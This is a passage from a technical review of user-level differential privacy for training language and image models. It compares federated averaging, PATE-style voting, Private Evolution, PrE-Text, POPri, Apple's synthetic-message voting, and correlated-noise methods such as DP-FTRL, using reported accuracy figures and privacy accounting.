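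Nearly all this evidence concerns record-level privacy. Under user-level privacy, the people most at risk of losing accuracy are those whose data, taken as a whole, would change the model in an unusual direction, such as the few users who write in a minority dialect. None of these studies measured how much accuracy such users lose at a meaningful user-level ε.

### Larger models: image embeddings

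The Reddit model was very small, even by 2017 standards. *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xu, Collins and colleagues, 2022) applied user-level privacy to a version of the image network ResNet-50 with about 24 million parameters. The network turns a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that is similar for pictures of the same person. The faces were synthetic, and each user held pictures of one person.

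This task is awkward for DP-FedAvg because the usual training method gives each person separate parameters in the network's last layer. With 10 million people, that layer would have 1.28 billion parameters, all of which would need noise. Xu and colleagues keep the last layer out of the shared model. They put users in groups of 32, give each group a temporary last layer for its members, and clip and add noise to only the changes to the rest of the network. They also start from a network trained on public images.

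At a threshold where it mistook different people for the same person once in 1,000 comparisons, the network correctly matched two pictures of the same person 75.6 percent of the time after ordinary training and 72.6 percent after private training with ε = 3.90 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The privacy guarantee uses the stricter replacement rule.

The loss of about 3 points understates the effect of the noise. Without noise, the same training method reached 79.1 percent, so the noise lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. The same amount of noise lowered the accuracy of a smaller network, with 2.4 million parameters, by only 1.3 points, from 68.9 to 67.6 percent. This supports Zhu and colleagues' argument that noise harms larger networks more. The larger network was still the better choice because it was so much more accurate without noise.

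The value of ε is again extrapolated. The real runs drew 2,048 users per round from a population of 9,047. The reported guarantee assumes 131,000 users per round from a population of 10 million, which would take 64 times as much computation per round. Using more computation to preserve accuracy thus still works at this size, but the loss of accuracy is visible and the guarantee requires more users than most companies have.

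### Where more computation stops helping

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* offers the most direct test of whether more computation can always make up for the accuracy lost to privacy. The researchers trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in hidden words, at 18 noise levels. They used a privacy accountant to work out which combinations of number of people, ε and computation would produce each noise level. The protected unit is one person, who nominally contributes one sequence of 512 tokens, although, as noted earlier, the experiments better match a setting where each person has an endless supply of text.

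For each number of people and each ε, they found a point beyond which more computation barely lowered the loss. The table gives the loss at that point:

| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct word. A loss of 4.62 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 percent, and a loss of 1.23 to 29 percent.

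With a billion people, strong privacy reduces accuracy little, since relaxing ε from 1 to 16 lowers the loss only from 1.36 to 1.22. With a million, the same change lowers it from 5.89 to 3.61. No amount of computation at ε = 1 can make up that difference, because larger cohorts bring diminishing returns, as described earlier for the Reddit experiment, so only more people or a larger ε can help.

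These results seem to contradict the Reddit experiment, which found almost no loss with fewer than a million users at ε = 4.63. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but model size probably explains much of the gap. An LSTM with 1.35 million parameters can't learn much more than common patterns even without noise, so its accuracy was easier for the private version to match. A larger model can learn more from the data, so it has more accuracy to lose when noise is added.

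Privacy also changes the best model size. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The researchers estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Developers who copy non-private settings waste much of their computation, since well-chosen settings gave similar results with 5 to 100 times less.

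These estimates apply to training from scratch. The study doesn't cover fine-tuning a public model, which usually requires learning far less from the private data. The estimates also depend on the batch-size shortcut, which the study's test only partly supported.

VaultGemma is a finished model that shows this kind of accuracy loss, though it protects sequences rather than users. The *VaultGemma* report compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1 percent, Gemma 3 scored 61.0 and GPT-2 scored 47.9. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent, Gemma 3 scored 39.8 and GPT-2 scored 6.0. Gemma 3 was also trained on different data, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between it and VaultGemma.

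### Facts that private models fail to learn

The low score on general knowledge suggests a loss that next-word accuracy can miss. In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues reported that private language models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including articles on artificial intelligence and science written after the model's original training data was collected. The privacy guarantee covered individual sequences of 512 tokens. The model then wrote articles from their titles alone, and a second model split the text into claims and checked each against the real article.

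| Share of claims supported | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning at ε = 8 brought no gain over the original model on the AI articles, but on the science articles it kept about a third of the gain from non-private fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning didn't noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, so the loss was mainly a failure to learn new facts. The private models replaced the missing facts with something else instead of leaving them out.

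Because automatic checking is imperfect, five graduate students also rated claims about AI. Among articles that had scored at least 50 percent, the students found that the source supported 54 percent of the non-private model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's at ε = 16.

The private model got more facts wrong than the non-private model, even though it often had lower perplexity on an article. Perplexity is the usual measure of quality, and a lower value normally indicates a better model. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads probability over more possible next words, which makes false alternatives more likely. These findings weaken any claim of negligible accuracy loss that rests on word prediction alone, including the Reddit result, although factual accuracy matters less for a keyboard that suggests single words than for a chatbot.

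A smaller experiment tested how often a fact must occur for a model to learn it. GPT-2 was trained for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, that appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. These thresholds are rough because there were only five facts at each frequency.

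Under user-level privacy, sixty sequences by the same author count as one unit, so a model can learn a fact only if many different people mention it. This protects a secret such as a door code, but it also prevents the model from learning about a rare disease that only two doctors in the data write about, because the definition of privacy doesn't distinguish secrets from useful knowledge.

### A comparison that would settle the question

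None of these studies compares private and non-private training of a current language model on the same users with the same amount of computation. A decisive experiment would need text from at least 10 million identifiable authors and a starting model trained only on public text. Researchers would fine-tune the model with and without user-level privacy at several computing budgets, choosing the best model size for each. They would repeat this with random subsets of 100,000 and a million authors. They would also train with large cohorts instead of estimating the results from small ones, and include the privacy loss from tuning in ε.

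If the private models match the non-private ones as the computing budget grows, privacy requires more computation rather than a loss of accuracy, as McMahan and colleagues argued. If their accuracy levels off below that of the non-private models, the remaining gap is the accuracy lost to privacy, and the researchers could use the subsets to measure how quickly it shrinks with more users. The comparison should also include the public starting model, because a developer who rejects private training may have to release that model instead. The researchers would also have to report accuracy for each held-out author and for facts that only a few authors mention, since an average over all words can hide losses in either.

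## Whether voting can train text models, and on what public data

McMahan and colleagues accepted in 2017 that PATE could protect whole users, but considered it unsuitable for language models because every word in the dictionary is a possible class. A language model learns by predicting the next word, so the teachers would have to choose among thousands of words in each vote. Researchers have since tried replacing these votes with votes on probabilities, on labels for whole passages and on finished texts. All of these methods need text that is treated as public, or a model trained on such text, and researchers disagree about whether it should count as public.

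### Why a vote on the next word is expensive

Suppose 250 teachers vote on the word that follows "I'll meet you at the". The dictionary has 10,000 words, and each count gets Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40, as in PATE's MNIST experiment. "Station" gets 50 votes, "office" gets 40, and the other votes are scattered. Nearly all the words get no votes, but their counts still get noise, and the largest of 10,000 noise values is typically about 150. "Station" would win less than 1 percent of the time, and the released word would usually be one that no teacher chose.

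Dictionary size is only part of the problem. One teacher can change the counts by the same amount however many words there are, so a larger dictionary doesn't require more noise on each count. With ten labels, the largest noise value among the other labels would typically be about 60. Going from ten labels to 10,000 therefore raises the number of votes the winning label needs by a factor of about 2.5.

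Disagreement among teachers is a bigger problem. Most sentences can continue in many ways, so teachers who predict different next words may all be right, whereas when teachers disagree about a handwritten digit, some of them are wrong. Even the non-private Reddit model's first choice was right for only 17.6 percent of words.

Papernot and colleagues found that split votes also cause the most privacy loss, so data-dependent accounting would help little here. In the worst case, labelling 1,000 words, or about two pages of text, gives an ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. By comparison, the Reddit model trained on about 1.2 billion tokens.

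A survey, *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023), adds that applying PATE directly takes a lot of computation. Language models generate text one word at a time, so a developer has to run every teacher model again for each word.

### Voting on probabilities and on whole passages

SeqPATE, a 2022 method, first uses a public language model to complete sentences from public openings, which avoids consulting the teachers after each word. Each teacher then gives its probabilities for the next word at every position in the completed sentences, and the student learns from the combined probabilities. According to *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering* (2024), SeqPATE averages the teachers' probabilities instead of counting votes. If half the teachers favour "station" and half favour "office", the student can learn that both are likely.

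Averaging doesn't remove the noise on thousands of unlikely words, so SeqPATE narrows the list of candidate words at each position. It also queries the teachers at fewer positions. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024) describes SeqPATE as protecting single training samples and sensitive phrases. As with the original PATE, a developer who wants user-level privacy has to give all of a user's text to one teacher.

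PromptPATE uses voting for text classification instead. The developer splits the private examples into groups and puts each group into a separate prompt for the same large language model. Each prompt acts as a teacher, without any training. The teachers vote on a label for a whole public passage, such as whether a review is positive, and the developer puts passages with their winning labels into the student's prompt as examples. McMahan and colleagues' objection doesn't apply because there are only a few classes, but the student learns only to classify text, not to write it.

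*Hot PATE* (2023) uses an ensemble of teachers to generate text. Each teacher produces probabilities for the next word, a private procedure combines them and draws one word, and every teacher continues from that word. The paper's main use is writing synthetic records that resemble sensitive ones. The procedure can keep details that many teachers support, such as a common symptom, and leave out identifying details that only one supports, such as a patient's name.

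Prompted teachers take little compute, so large ensembles are practical. With twice as many teachers, the developer can double the noise without making it more likely to change the result. Doubling the noise cuts the privacy loss per word to a quarter, so the same privacy budget covers four times as many words. *Hot PATE* therefore identifies the amount of sensitive data as the main bottleneck. For user-level privacy, the bottleneck is the number of users, because each teacher needs at least one user of its own.

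### Voting on finished texts

Lin and colleagues proposed a different kind of vote in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023). In their method, *Private Evolution*, a public model generates candidate images, and each private image votes for the candidate most similar to it. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2* (2024) adapted the method to text.

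1. A public language model writes a set of candidate texts without using any private data.
2. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Each private text votes for the candidate with the closest embedding.
4. The developer adds Gaussian noise to every count and discards counts below a threshold.
5. The developer draws candidates in proportion to the remaining counts, and a public model writes variations of them. These become the candidates for the next round.

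*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) analyses the procedure as clustering, in which the candidates gradually move towards the private data. Only the vote uses private text, so generating variations and training a model on the final texts cause no further privacy loss.

Suppose 1,000 users each have one private message, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20. The developer subtracts a threshold of 40 from each noisy count and replaces negative results with zero.

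| Candidate about | Votes | With noise | After the threshold | Share of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner plans | 520 | 531 | 491 | 57% |
| A work meeting | 310 | 294 | 254 | 30% |
| A late parcel | 150 | 155 | 115 | 13% |
| Kidney dialysis | 20 | −9 | 0 | 0% |

In the notation of *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026), each private text contributes a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Removing a user lowers one count by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and each round has zCDP parameter ρ = 1/(2 · 20²) = 0.00125. After ten rounds, ρ is 0.0125, which gives an ε of about 0.84 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Under the replacement rule, the sensitivity is √2 and ε is about 1.2.

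With the same voters, noise and worst-case accounting, PATE could release ten single words for this privacy loss, while Private Evolution gets ten rounds of feedback on complete messages. Private Evolution can also learn from a split vote, because it uses all the counts to estimate how common each kind of message is. In PATE, a split vote usually fails because one answer has to win. The last row of the table shows Private Evolution's weakness, as 20 people's messages about dialysis have no influence on the next round.

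The example gives user-level privacy only because each user has one message. A user with 50 messages could cast 50 votes for the same candidate. Hiding them would take noise with a standard deviation of 1,000, which would obscure the 520 votes for dinner plans. One remedy, used in kNN-DPFL, is to let each user divide a single vote among the candidates, which keeps the sensitivity at 1 or below.

### PrE-Text against DP-FedAvg

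*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of vote to train models on text that stays on users' devices. The server sends every user the embeddings of up to 2,048 candidates. Each user counts how many of their texts are closest to each candidate and adds a share of the noise to the counts. A secure sum then reveals only the noisy totals. The method assumes a cap on the number of texts per user, which limits the sensitivity.

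After 11 rounds, the server collects the candidates that survived in any round and uses LLaMA-2-7B, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, to generate 2 million similar texts. The server then trains the final model on these texts. The main experiment used DistilGPT2 as the final model, which has 82 million parameters and is small enough for a phone.

The experiment had 1,250 simulated users and user-level privacy guarantees of ε = 1.29 and ε = 7.58, both with δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows next-word accuracy at ε = 1.29. The second column is for a model trained on public web text, and the third is for a model trained on public text that LLaMA-2-7B had expanded to 2 million texts. Neither model used private data.

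| Data | Public text | Expanded public text | DP-FedAvg | DP-FTRL | PrE-Text | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | 69.5% | 70.2% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 71.8% | 73.0% |
| Forums | 65.0% | 66.1% | 66.3% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Microblogs | 65.8% | 66.9% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Coding questions | 62.1% | 63.3% | 63.6% | 64.5% | 65.0% | 68.0% |

PrE-Text had the highest accuracy of the private methods on all four datasets, but part of its advantage came from LLaMA-2-7B. DP-FedAvg and DP-FTRL started from the model in the second column and didn't use the larger model's texts. On job adverts and microblogs, training on the expanded public text alone gave higher accuracy than DP-FedAvg with private data. PrE-Text's votes added 1.1 to 1.7 points over the expanded public text, while DP-FedAvg added 0.6 to 1.5 points to its starting model and DP-FTRL added 0.8 to 2.4.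 These gains aren't strictly comparable, because improving a weaker model is easier. A fairer test would start DP-FedAvg from the model in the third column.

The experiment's small number of users also put averaging at a disadvantage. If all 1,250 users take part in each of 100 rounds, ε = 1.29 requires a noise multiplier above 30. For a model with 82 million parameters, the noise on the average update is then more than 200 times as long as the clipping limit. In the Reddit experiment, the noise was less than a quarter as long as the clipping limit.

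Hou and colleagues also simulated the users, dividing each dataset among them at random, so the experiment doesn't test how voting works when people write about different things.

The reduced load on users' devices is less open to dispute. In each round, a user uploads at most 2,048 numbers instead of 82 million and downloads about a hundredth as much as with DP-FedAvg. Processing a text takes about half a second instead of three, because the device only computes embeddings and does no training.

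Voting can also improve models that don't fit on a phone, whereas DP-FedAvg would require every participating device to hold and train the whole model. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 synthetic texts at ε = 1.29 raised its accuracy on job adverts from 45.8 to 52.2 percent, close to the 52.6 percent it reached without privacy. On coding questions, its accuracy rose only from 46.0 to 47.5 percent.

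Having users send paraphrases of their text instead of votes works much worse. In DP-Prompt, each device paraphrases its user's text with enough randomness to protect the user and sends the result to the server. At ε = 1.29, its accuracy on job adverts was 67.3 percent, lower than with public text alone. A server can't add up paraphrases as it can votes, so each paraphrase needs enough noise to protect the user by itself.

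### POPri and scores for every candidate

*Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single choice with a score for every candidate. In its method, POPri, the server writes ten candidates for each of 1,800 prompts. Each user's device scores all 18,000 candidates by their average similarity to the user's own texts. The device clips the vector of scores to length 1 and adds noise, and a secure sum combines the vectors from all users.

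For each prompt, the server takes the candidates with the highest and fifth-highest totals. It trains the generating model, LLaMA-3-8B, to prefer the higher-ranked one, using a standard technique for learning from preferences. The fifth-ranked candidate worked better than the worst one, because the model learns little from a very poor candidate. With the second-ranked candidate, noise might have reversed the order of the pair.

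The researchers tested POPri on 57,000 abstracts of biology papers from bioRxiv and 134,000 speeches and debates from the parliaments of three countries. All the text was newer than LLaMA-3-8B's training data. These are the next-word accuracies of DistilGPT2 at ε = 1 and δ = 3 × 10⁻⁶, with every user taking part in every round:

| Data | Public model | DP-FedAvg | DP-FTRL | Private Evolution | POPri | No privacy |
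|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioRxiv | 60.6% | 61.7% | 61.8% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| Parliaments | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 70.4% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

On bioRxiv, POPri closed 69 percent of the gap between the public model and non-private training, while DP-FedAvg closed about 10 percent. The difference is much larger than in the PrE-Text experiment, and averaging had far more users here. But the public model in the table is DistilGPT2 without fine-tuning. There is no result for DistilGPT2 trained on LLaMA-3-8B's texts without votes, so we can't tell how much of the 8-point gain came from private feedback and how much from the larger model's knowledge of biology.

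DP-FedAvg's accuracy was the same at ε = 7 as at ε = 1 on both datasets. If noise had been the main obstacle, accuracy should have been higher at ε = 7, where there is less noise. Too few rounds or poorly chosen settings may have limited DP-FedAvg's accuracy, so the comparison in the table is weaker evidence than it seems of how much privacy reduces accuracy.

The guarantee also covers less than all of a person's data, because each abstract or speech counts as one user and a politician may have given hundreds of speeches. The researchers define adjacent datasets by replacing one user's data, but their sensitivity of 1 is correct only for adding or removing a user. Under their definition, ε would be roughly twice as high.

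POPri moves work from users to the server. In the bioRxiv experiment with 1,000 users per round, a user uploaded 18,000 numbers, while federated averaging requires about 4,500 times as many. The server used almost four hours of GPU time per round, compared with about five minutes for Private Evolution.

*Resource-Adaptive Federated Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2026) combines voting with private fine-tuning for organisations with unequal computing resources. Those with powerful hardware privately fine-tune a text generator, and the others vote on the texts it produces. In the paper's tests, the votes made the synthetic text more representative of all the organisations' data.

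### Apple's votes on synthetic messages

In April 2025, Apple described a similar system for improving features such as email summaries. Apple writes synthetic messages on many topics, for example an invitation to play tennis, and sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share Device Analytics. Each device compares the embeddings with a small sample of the owner's recent emails, which stay on the device, and sends back a noisy signal indicating which one is closest. Apple learns which messages are most often the closest across all users. It can use these messages to train or test models, or it can vary them, for example by replacing "tennis" with "soccer", and run another round.

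Apple had begun using the method in beta software and planned to extend it to other users who share Device Analytics. In its account, Apple gives no ε or δ and doesn't say how often a device may vote or whether the guarantee covers all of a person's votes together. For the short prompts people type to create custom emoji, Apple says hundreds of people must use a term before it can discover the term. The systems used for those prompts also set the noise for the email votes.

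A threshold of hundreds of people doesn't determine ε. In the emoji system, each device sometimes sends a random answer instead of the true one. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates and a device tells the truth half the time. It is then about 1,000 times as likely to send a given candidate when that candidate is its true answer as when another one is, so ε is 6.9 for a single vote. To get ε = 1, a device would have to send a random answer more than 99 percent of the time. Apple's description is consistent with both values. Apple also removes identifiers from the signals, which could make the overall guarantee much stronger, but it gives no figure for the overall guarantee either.

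In June 2026, Apple still stated without exception that it did not use private personal data or user interactions to train its foundation models. *Siri AI und KI-Training* (MacTechNews) reports that Apple added an exception after the end of August for users who explicitly choose to help improve the models. When Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, the setup screen for its new Siri offered the choices "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026) reports that people who agree allow Apple to collect their text and audio interactions with Siri, Dictation and Translate to improve its foundation models.

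This permission is separate from Device Analytics. A privacy notice from Apple, also dated September 14, 2026, says that Apple may still use "privacy preserving techniques" to learn about aggregate trends from people who share Device Analytics, including trends in the content that its AI features process. Apple (2026), a list of training data sources published in January, uses almost identical wording. Apple has therefore kept its permission to collect votes, but neither document mentions synthetic emails, so they don't confirm that this system is still running.

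The two permissions offer very different protection, because voting sends Apple a noisy choice among messages Apple wrote, while the other permission sends it what people said or typed. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, which covers the earlier version of that setting, says that Apple may store and review the recordings and text under random identifiers, and may keep Translate requests for up to two years. Replacing a name with a random identifier does not make a recording differentially private, and a guarantee for someone's votes doesn't cover recordings that person shares.

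### Whether public text is public

Voting requires public data. PATE needs public examples to label, and *Private Text Generation by Seeding Large Language Model Prompts* (2025) notes that these must come from a domain similar to that of the private data. Private Evolution and its successors need a public model that can write plausible candidates. DP-FedAvg needs neither, and McMahan and colleagues trained their Reddit model from random parameters. But most private training of larger language models now starts from a public model too. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that private fine-tuning of such models has reduced accuracy only modestly, and cites research on cases where good accuracy requires public pretraining.

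Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini questioned this practice in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022). Their main objection is that text from the web may itself be private. Suppose someone posts a former partner's address on a forum. A company trains a base model on the forum, then fine-tunes it on customers' messages at ε = 1. The privacy proof treats the base model as fixed, so the guarantee doesn't cover the address, even if the finished model can output it. Tramèr and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" could harm people and weaken public trust in differential privacy.

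One reply is to limit the claim, as Hou, Wang and colleagues do. They acknowledge that people may not have consented to the use of their public text, and they make no privacy claim about the data used to train LLaMA-3-8B. This makes the guarantee accurate, but it doesn't protect a person whose address is in the base model. Google addressed the objection more directly by training VaultGemma on web text with differential privacy. For now, developers have to choose between a capable base model with no guarantee for its public text and a weaker one, like VaultGemma, whose guarantee covers sequences and not people.

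Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that standard tests show how well public models adapt to sensitive data, which may look unlike anything common on the web. The experiments on voting don't settle this. PrE-Text used parts of a public web collection, and LLaMA-2-7B may have trained on the same text. POPri avoided that overlap by using newer text, but its biology abstracts and parliamentary speeches are still familiar kinds of public writing. Berrada and colleagues found that private fine-tuning worked well on medical images, which are closer to a sensitive domain. No comparable test exists for voting on private messages.

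Their last objection is that the most useful public models are too large for people's own devices, so people would have to send private data to a company that can run them. Voting addresses this well during training, because the large model stays on the server and the private text stays on the phone. The finished model can also be small enough to run on the phone. If it is too large, as in the experiment with LLaMA-2-7B, people send their text to the server whenever they use it.

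Another weakness of voting is that users can only choose among texts that the public model has written. Hou, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes only in English and users whose private text is all in Spanish. Each user still has to vote for some English text, and these votes may reinforce a model that is useless to them. With DP-FedAvg, by contrast, Spanish text changes the parameters directly. Clipping and noise may hide much of that change if there are few Spanish speakers, but a large group can still teach the model Spanish.

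A developer could at least detect the problem by having each device send one extra noisy bit indicating whether even the closest candidate is very different from the user's own text. If many devices report that it is, the public model is missing a kind of text that matters to those users, and more rounds of voting are unlikely to help unless the model's variations on the candidates happen to produce it.

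## Whether real training can meet the sampling assumption

DP-FedAvg's privacy proof assumes that the server includes each user in a round independently, with a known probability, and that nobody finds out who took part. Without that secrecy, ε in the Reddit experiment would be about 53 instead of 4.63. McMahan and colleagues could meet the assumption because they had all the posts in one dataset and controlled the sampling. A company that trains on people's phones has much less control over who takes part. Developers who have all the data in one place often skip the sampling because it is inconvenient.

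### Which phones take part

A phone takes part in federated training only while it is charging, idle and on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi. As Xu and colleagues explain, the server therefore can't draw users uniformly at random. It has to choose among the available phones, and that group changes with the time of day. The server has many more chances to select a phone that is left on the charger all day than one that is charged for an hour.

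Google's figures show how uneven the selection can be. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the training of a Japanese keyboard model over 3,000 rounds and 38 days. Of the 35.5 million devices that were available at least once, only 8.5 million contributed to the model. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one but finished none, for example because the phone stopped charging. The server was more likely to select devices that were available often or at unpopular hours.

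Training on real phones violates the proof's sampling assumption in two ways. The server selects some phones with a higher probability than the privacy calculation uses, so their true ε is higher than the calculated one. Participation is also partly predictable, whereas the proof requires it to be random from the observer's point of view. For example, an observer who knows that someone charges their phone only at night can rule out the daytime rounds.

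Phones could in principle randomise their own participation. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) discusses one such scheme, random check-ins, but points out that each phone might have to track how many rounds the server completes while the phone is available. Google had already trained keyboard models with DP-FedAvg by 2020. According to Xu and colleagues, the researchers tested those models for memorisation but gave no formal guarantee.

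### Shuffled batches in the data centre

Independent sampling is awkward even in a data centre, where the developer can choose any record at any time. It produces batches of varying size, but some hardware, such as Google's TPU chips, needs every batch to have the same shape. Picking random records is also slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory. Most developers therefore shuffle the records, cut them into equal batches and go through them in order. They then calculate ε as if they had sampled each batch independently.

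This habit goes back to the original DP-SGD paper in 2016, where Abadi and colleagues wrote that they shuffled the data for efficiency but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) adds that shuffling is already standard in non-private training, so developers can add privacy to their existing software without redesigning it.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated how much the shortcut changes ε. For one pass over the data in 10,000 batches, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, independent sampling gives an ε below 1.96, while shuffling gives an ε above 10.994. The developer would report a permitted probability ratio of about 7, when the true ratio is about 60,000. Processing the data in a fixed order gives an ε of about 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise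 level. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, the reported ε would be below 0.031 and the true one above 0.26.

Shuffling gives so little protection because the other records can reveal which batch contains the target record. Suppose that each batch has 100 records, the target record raises a certain parameter by 1, and every other record lowers it by 1. The sum is −98 for the target's batch and −100 for every other batch. If a blank record takes the target's place, that batch's sum is −99. When the noise is low, an attacker can find the batch in either case, so the random order no longer hides anything. With independent sampling, including the target doesn't displace another record, so the rest of the batch doesn't reveal whether the target is in it.

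Independent sampling can pick the same record several times in one pass, and Chua and colleagues found that shuffling has the smaller δ when ε is large enough. But developers usually report values of ε in the range where treating shuffled batches as independently sampled understates the privacy loss.

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, found that the gap is also substantial over several passes. They developed a practical way to sample independently at large scale by spreading the work over many machines. A developer who trains in a data centre can therefore meet the assumption with some extra engineering, whether sampling records or users, but a developer who trains on phones has no comparable fix.

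### Noise that cancels in running sums

Kairouz and colleagues gave up the privacy gain from sampling and looked for another way to reduce the harm from noise. Their method, DP-FTRL, is named after "follow the regularised leader", an algorithm for learning from a stream of data. In its federated form, the phones train and clip their updates as in DP-FedAvg, and only the noise the server adds is different.

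The model after any round is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far, so the noise that harms the model is the noise in this sum. In DP-FedAvg, the server adds independent noise in every round, so the variance of the total noise after four rounds is four times that of a single round. DP-FTRL instead makes the noise in later rounds cancel some of the noise from earlier rounds.

In a run of four rounds, for example, the server draws four noise terms: A for the update of round 1, B for the sum of the updates from rounds 1 and 2, C for the update of round 3, and D for the sum of all four updates.

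| Round | Noise the server adds | Total noise in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B − A | B |
| 3 | C | B + C |
| 4 | D − B − C | D |

In round 2, the server replaces A with B. In round 4, it removes B and C, leaving only D. For longer runs, the server arranges the sums as a binary tree, with single rounds at the bottom, then pairs, then groups of four, and so on.

The cancellation requires more noise in each term, because a user who takes part in round 1 changes three of the sums, those with the noise terms A, B and D. For the same privacy, each term needs three times the variance that DP-FedAvg's noise would need in each round without sampling. If that DP-FedAvg variance is 1, the total variance after each round is 3, 3, 6 and 3 with the tree and 1, 2, 3 and 4 with independent noise, so the tree isn't worthwhile for four rounds. With 1,024 rounds, a user who takes part once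 changes at most 11 sums, and the running total never contains more than ten noise terms. The total variance is at most 110 and falls to 11 after the last round, while independent noise reaches 1,024. The noise in the finished model therefore has about a tenth of the standard deviation of independent noise.

None of this depends on the order in which users take part or on keeping that order secret. Kairouz and colleagues tested the method on a next-word model for Stack Overflow, with 100 users per round, 1,600 rounds and user-level privacy. DP-FTRL reached about 21 percent accuracy at ε = 18.7. DP-FedAvg, even with full credit for sampling, reached about 19 percent at ε = 18.2, though it did better than DP-FTRL at small ε. With four times as many users per round, DP-FTRL beat the original DP-FedAvg runs across the range of ε. Without credit for sampling, which is the realistic case on phones,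 DP-FedAvg with 100 users never came close to those runs.

The guarantee does depend on how often a user takes part. In the four-round example, a user who takes part in rounds 1 and 2 can change the sum of those rounds by 2S instead of S. The conference version of Kairouz and colleagues' paper did not account for this when one tree covers several passes over the data, and the later version corrects the error. The correction raised the ε at which DP-FTRL starts to outperform sampled DP-SGD in long image-recognition runs. It didn't affect the Stack Overflow results, because those runs started a new tree for each pass.

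### Choosing what to cancel

The tree is one way to correlate noise, but usually not the best. A simpler rule is to draw fresh noise z in every round and subtract half of the previous round's draw. The table compares this rule with the other methods over the same four rounds. The last three columns give the variance of the total noise at equal privacy for a user who takes part once.

| Round | Noise the server adds | Total noise in the model | Independent | Tree | Half subtracted |
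|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | z₁ | 1 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | z₂ − ½z₁ | z₂ + ½z₁ | 2 | 3 | 1.66 |
| 3 | z₃ − ½z₂ | z₃ + ½z₂ + ½z₁ | 3 | 6 | 1.99 |
| 4 | z₄ − ½z₃ | z₄ + ½z₃ + ½z₂ + ½z₁ | 4 | 3 | 2.32 |

The factor of 1.33 arises because an observer can undo the correlation in the noise. The observer adds half of the first published update to the second, half of that result to the third, and so on, which leaves independent noise in each result. A contribution from round 1 then appears at full size in the first result and at a half, a quarter and an eighth of its size in the next three. The squares of these four numbers add up to 1.33, so the variance has to rise by that factor.

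Subtracting all of the previous noise would leave only the latest draw in the model. But the observer would then see the user's full contribution four times, each time with fresh noise, so the variance would have to be 4 in every round. The best rule subtracts only part of the previous noise.

*Matrix factorisation* turns this into a general method. Let X be the list of the rounds' summed updates, and let A be the triangular matrix of ones that turns X into running sums. The developer chooses two matrices with A = BC, and the running sums with noise are

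B(CX + Z) = AX + BZ,

where Z is independent noise. C determines the sensitivity, and B determines how much noise reaches the model. In training, the server simply adds C⁻¹Z to the updates. Independent noise is the case in which C is the identity matrix. As Dong and Ganesh (2026), in *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling*, explain, moving C away from the identity requires more noise per round but makes the noise accumulate more slowly.

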